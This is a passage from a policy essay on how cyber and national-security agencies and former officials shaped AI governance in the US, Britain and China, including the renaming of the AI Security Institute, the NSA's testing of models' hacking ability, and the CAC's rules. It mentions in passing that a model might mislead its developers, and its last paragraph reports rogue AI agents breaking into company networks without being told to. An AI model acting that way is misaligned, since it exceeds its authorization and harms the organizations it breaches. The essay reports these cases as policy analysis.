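Only two of the four were cyber officials who moved to an AI company, and Sellitto spent time at an AI institute in between. Anthropic seems to have been hiring for national security more broadly. It appointed Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, to the same oversight trust, citing his years at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress. It also advertised for a *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber*, with at least nine years' experience, to run the company's cyber policy. The role reports to the head of national security policy, whose own background is in China policy, so Anthropic treats cyber as one branch of national security.

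### The revolving door

Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents, attacked Nakasone's appointment the next morning. He thought there could be only one reason to put a former NSA director on the board, and he wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," in a post quoted in *Fortune* (Roytburg, 2024).

People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to put in an email, so OpenAI's records would interest any intelligence service. But Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board is weak evidence of a secret arrangement with the government. American law already lets the government order internet companies to hand over foreigners' messages, regardless of who sits on their boards. A director with his background might matter more when the law leaves the company a choice, because he could make cooperation seem normal.

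The more common worry about a revolving door is that officials go easy on an industry they hope to join, and that companies later profit from the former officials' contacts. Chhabra's case raises this worry most directly, because he helped write the chip controls, knows how the government runs them, and now represents a company with a stake in them.

These hires did not secure good relations with the government for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* described the company's relations with Washington as deeply strained when Cuéllar arrived, and mentioned a Pentagon blacklisting and disputes over exports. This counts against the idea that a company can capture a government by hiring its former officials, but it is an imperfect test because Chhabra had served a Democratic president and the company was dealing with a Republican one.

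The case for these hires is strongest when the job is to protect the company. A model's weights can be very expensive to produce, and a thief can copy them. Few software engineers have had to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which Nakasone had done for years. Companies also need staff who can work with agencies that handle secrets, especially once those agencies start testing models. The case is weaker for decisions about safety in general, because a board member cannot judge whether a model will mislead its own developers just from knowing how intruders behave.

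### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. The government promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing all control of AI. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

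He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. It would also work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and draw on expertise from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

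Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Other programs in his department would deal with bias. He also kept one of the institute's original subjects, the possibility that the models themselves, rather than people misusing them, might be dangerous.

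Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with its new team and explicit list of subjects to avoid. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. There is some support for this, since the advisory board of the task force that became the institute included a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the 2025 announcement ruled out work on bias, which the 2023 announcement had mentioned.

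The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, told UKAuthority that the government appeared to be moving from "safety" to "national security", and noted that the government had just declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The AI Now Institute in New York objected to the partnership with the defense laboratory, which it saw as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of advanced AI. It also pointed out that such models have security flaws, so relying on them for defense could make a country less safe. Cyber specialists such as Lohn had been giving the same warning since 2020.

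The critics were right about unfair treatment, which the institute stopped studying. They had less reason to worry about research on losing control of AI. Under its new name, the institute continued the safety research that philanthropists concerned with AI risk cared about most, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

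The National Cyber Security Centre played a small part in this. In 2023 it had published guidelines with its American counterpart on building AI systems securely. In 2025 the government named the centre as a partner but left the institute in the science and technology department. Kyle, who announced the decision, was a politician without a background in cyber policy.

### The NSA and the other American cyber agencies

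The United States gave its cyber agencies more authority than Britain did. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work among three of them. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks and helps companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The national cyber director, a post Congress created in 2021, coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

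Under the order, the NSA and other agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting the other agencies, uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developers and the government choose those partners together, and the early access is meant to let defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

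CISA's tasks are more traditional. It issues binding instructions to civilian agencies and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including the covered models. It also joins the NSA in an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. The clearinghouse is meant to keep companies and agencies from duplicating one another's searches for software flaws, to confirm the flaws they find, and to get the repairs distributed. It adapts the older practice of vulnerability disclosure to software that can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. The national cyber director leads almost none of the work under the order, though the other agencies have to consult him on most of it.

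President Biden's 2023 order had singled out models mainly by the amount of compute used to train them. A developer can calculate that before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. The NSA's test measures ability directly, but only at hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

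The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if large developers stayed out or if 30 days were too short to find the risks, and that government databases of model details and unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which may make other companies question how voluntary the arrangement is.

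Another difficulty with the NSA is that it attacks networks as well as defending them. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps with both, and up to 30 days of early access would give the agency time to find flaws for its own operations. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models but doesn't specify them. Outsiders couldn't check the testing framework for those limits either, because it wasn't public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed the framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it was still unpublished. The cyberspace commission in The Hague had asked governments to decide openly when to reveal software flaws and when to keep them secret.

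The NSA has been eager for the role. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs the NSA and several other agencies to help companies protect their data centers and most advanced technology. The NSA is to do this new work through its AI Security Center, which Nakasone started in 2023.

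By contrast, the AI task force that Trump announced on October 4 is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the secretaries of defense and the treasury are members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, the previous AI czar, are outside advisers. None of these people made a career in cyber policy, and neither CISA's director nor the national cyber director is among them.

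The task force also covers more than hacking. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies and infrastructure operators. Clayton promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The report will cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. The charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats but warns against overregulation.

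In November the movement between the two fields went the other way. Trump replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with Clayton, the official in charge of AI, until the Senate could confirm Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton had already been working closely with the cyber office and the NSA on AI. Davies had been chief information security officer at Unilever and at Estée Lauder. That month Trump also nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. Davies and LoSapio have backgrounds in protecting large organizations' networks, while Sellitto's background is in diplomacy and Buchanan's is in scholarship.

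### China's Cyberspace Administration

China had made a cyber agency responsible for AI well before this. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) grew out of an internet information office that the government created in 2011. Since 2014 it has also served as the staff of a Communist Party body on cybersecurity and digital policy, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its mandate includes protecting networks and personal data and controlling what people publish and read online. Chinese officials treat banned content as a security problem, so the CAC combines some of CISA's work with censorship.

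It wrote three main sets of AI rules with other ministries, including the police ministry each time.

| Subject | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personalized recommendations; do not use their data to charge them unfair prices; protect delivery workers' pay and rest; register influential algorithms with the CAC |
| Synthetic media, or "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Label content that might mislead people; get consent before editing someone's face or voice; check users' identities |
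| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawfully obtained training data; keep output in line with "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion |

The first set of rules, from 2022, grew partly out of a dispute over news. In 2017 the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, attacked the app Toutiao for letting an algorithm choose what people read, a choice the party reserved for editors it supervised. Regulators in Beijing briefly suspended parts of the app that December. To address this, the rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and control which topics trend.

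The CAC's background shows most clearly in how it chooses which services to supervise most closely. It chooses those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning that they can spread views widely or help people organize. The phrase comes from rules that the CAC and the police ministry wrote in 2018 for blogs, forums and similar services. Biden's order used large amounts of compute as its criterion and Trump's uses hacking ability, while China's rules use influence over the public. Under the Chinese rules, a modest chatbot with millions of users therefore gets closer supervision than a powerful model that stays inside a laboratory.

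Much of the enforcement method also came from internet regulation. China's 2017 cybersecurity law already required many online services to check users' real names and keep records. The AI rules extended these requirements to new products and added a registry of algorithms. A national cybersecurity standards committee supplied the technical details, publishing requirements in February 2024 that companies could use to prepare for the security assessment. A chatbot had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list, and could refuse no more than 5 percent of those on a permitted list. The last limit was meant to stop companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse to discuss politics, history or religion at all.

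The cyber agency's April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data and their chatbots' answers were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Companies and scholars objected, and officials responsible for economic growth moderated the agency's demands. The final version, which the economic planning agency and the science ministry also signed, called for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public in mainland China.

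China's rules on recommendation algorithms cover workers and consumers, whom CSET's cyber specialists mostly left out of their early studies. A cyber agency with a broad enough mandate can therefore consider a wide range of AI's effects on people. In China, that broad mandate also makes AI companies responsible for censorship.

### From "safety" to "security"

The vocabulary changed in the United States as well as in Britain. CNAS replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its project on AI and stability. Trump's June 2026 order has "security" in its title and is mostly about hacking, whereas Biden's 2023 order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title and covered much more.

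Other name changes fit the pattern less well because they dropped "safety" without adopting "security". In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international summit series that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

China can't serve as a test of this kind because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework for AI risks with the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covered both attacks on AI systems and the possibility of people losing control of them.

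Cyber specialists had little to do with most of the renaming. A politician announced it in Britain, and CNAS's AI staff had mainly studied weapons and China. Buchanan, the American cyber scholar with the most influence over AI policy, was special advisor on AI in the Biden White House while the government was still using both words. If cyber specialists had been driving the change, it should have begun then.

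The change of government better explains the American shift from "safety" to "security". Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit on February 11, 2025, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. To many Republicans, "safety" suggested regulation and policing of speech, while "security" suggested foreign enemies and criminals, so the administration could act on AI in the name of security despite its dislike of regulation. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, linked the 2026 order's narrow focus to the administration's wish to avoid burdensome rules.

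Britain's Labour government had taken office in July 2024 and kept the institute's old name for seven months. Kyle changed it three days after Vance's speech and ruled out work on bias and free speech, the subjects that annoyed the Trump administration most. He did not mention American politics, and the criminal misuse team must have taken some time to plan. Still, the timing suggests that Britain was adjusting to the change of government in Washington more than to its own.

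The growing abilities of the models matter more for 2026. Kyle's point about rising capabilities was partly a forecast when Britain renamed its institute, because AI did not carry out most of a real intrusion by itself until later that year. By the following spring, the rise was visible. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Trump signed his order two months later, and the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained it to members by citing models that can find new flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help.

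The government acted because of the models' abilities, but it had a choice about which agency to put in charge. The Commerce Department's renamed center was already testing models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and could have run a classified test with help from the intelligence agencies. The NSA had hackers, secure facilities and detailed knowledge of foreign operations, and it was ready to start. The cyber institutions influenced this choice, since a country without a large signals intelligence agency would have had to put somebody else in charge. The NSA's expertise then helped decide which part of the danger from the models the government would measure.

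The new arrangements may not suit the incidents that came just before them. According to Stanciuc, the testing framework arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. An agent that breaks into a network without being told to causes a security incident through a failure of safety in the older sense, because the system did something its developers did not intend. Trump's order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but it has no comparable instruction for cases in which an agent does so without being told to.
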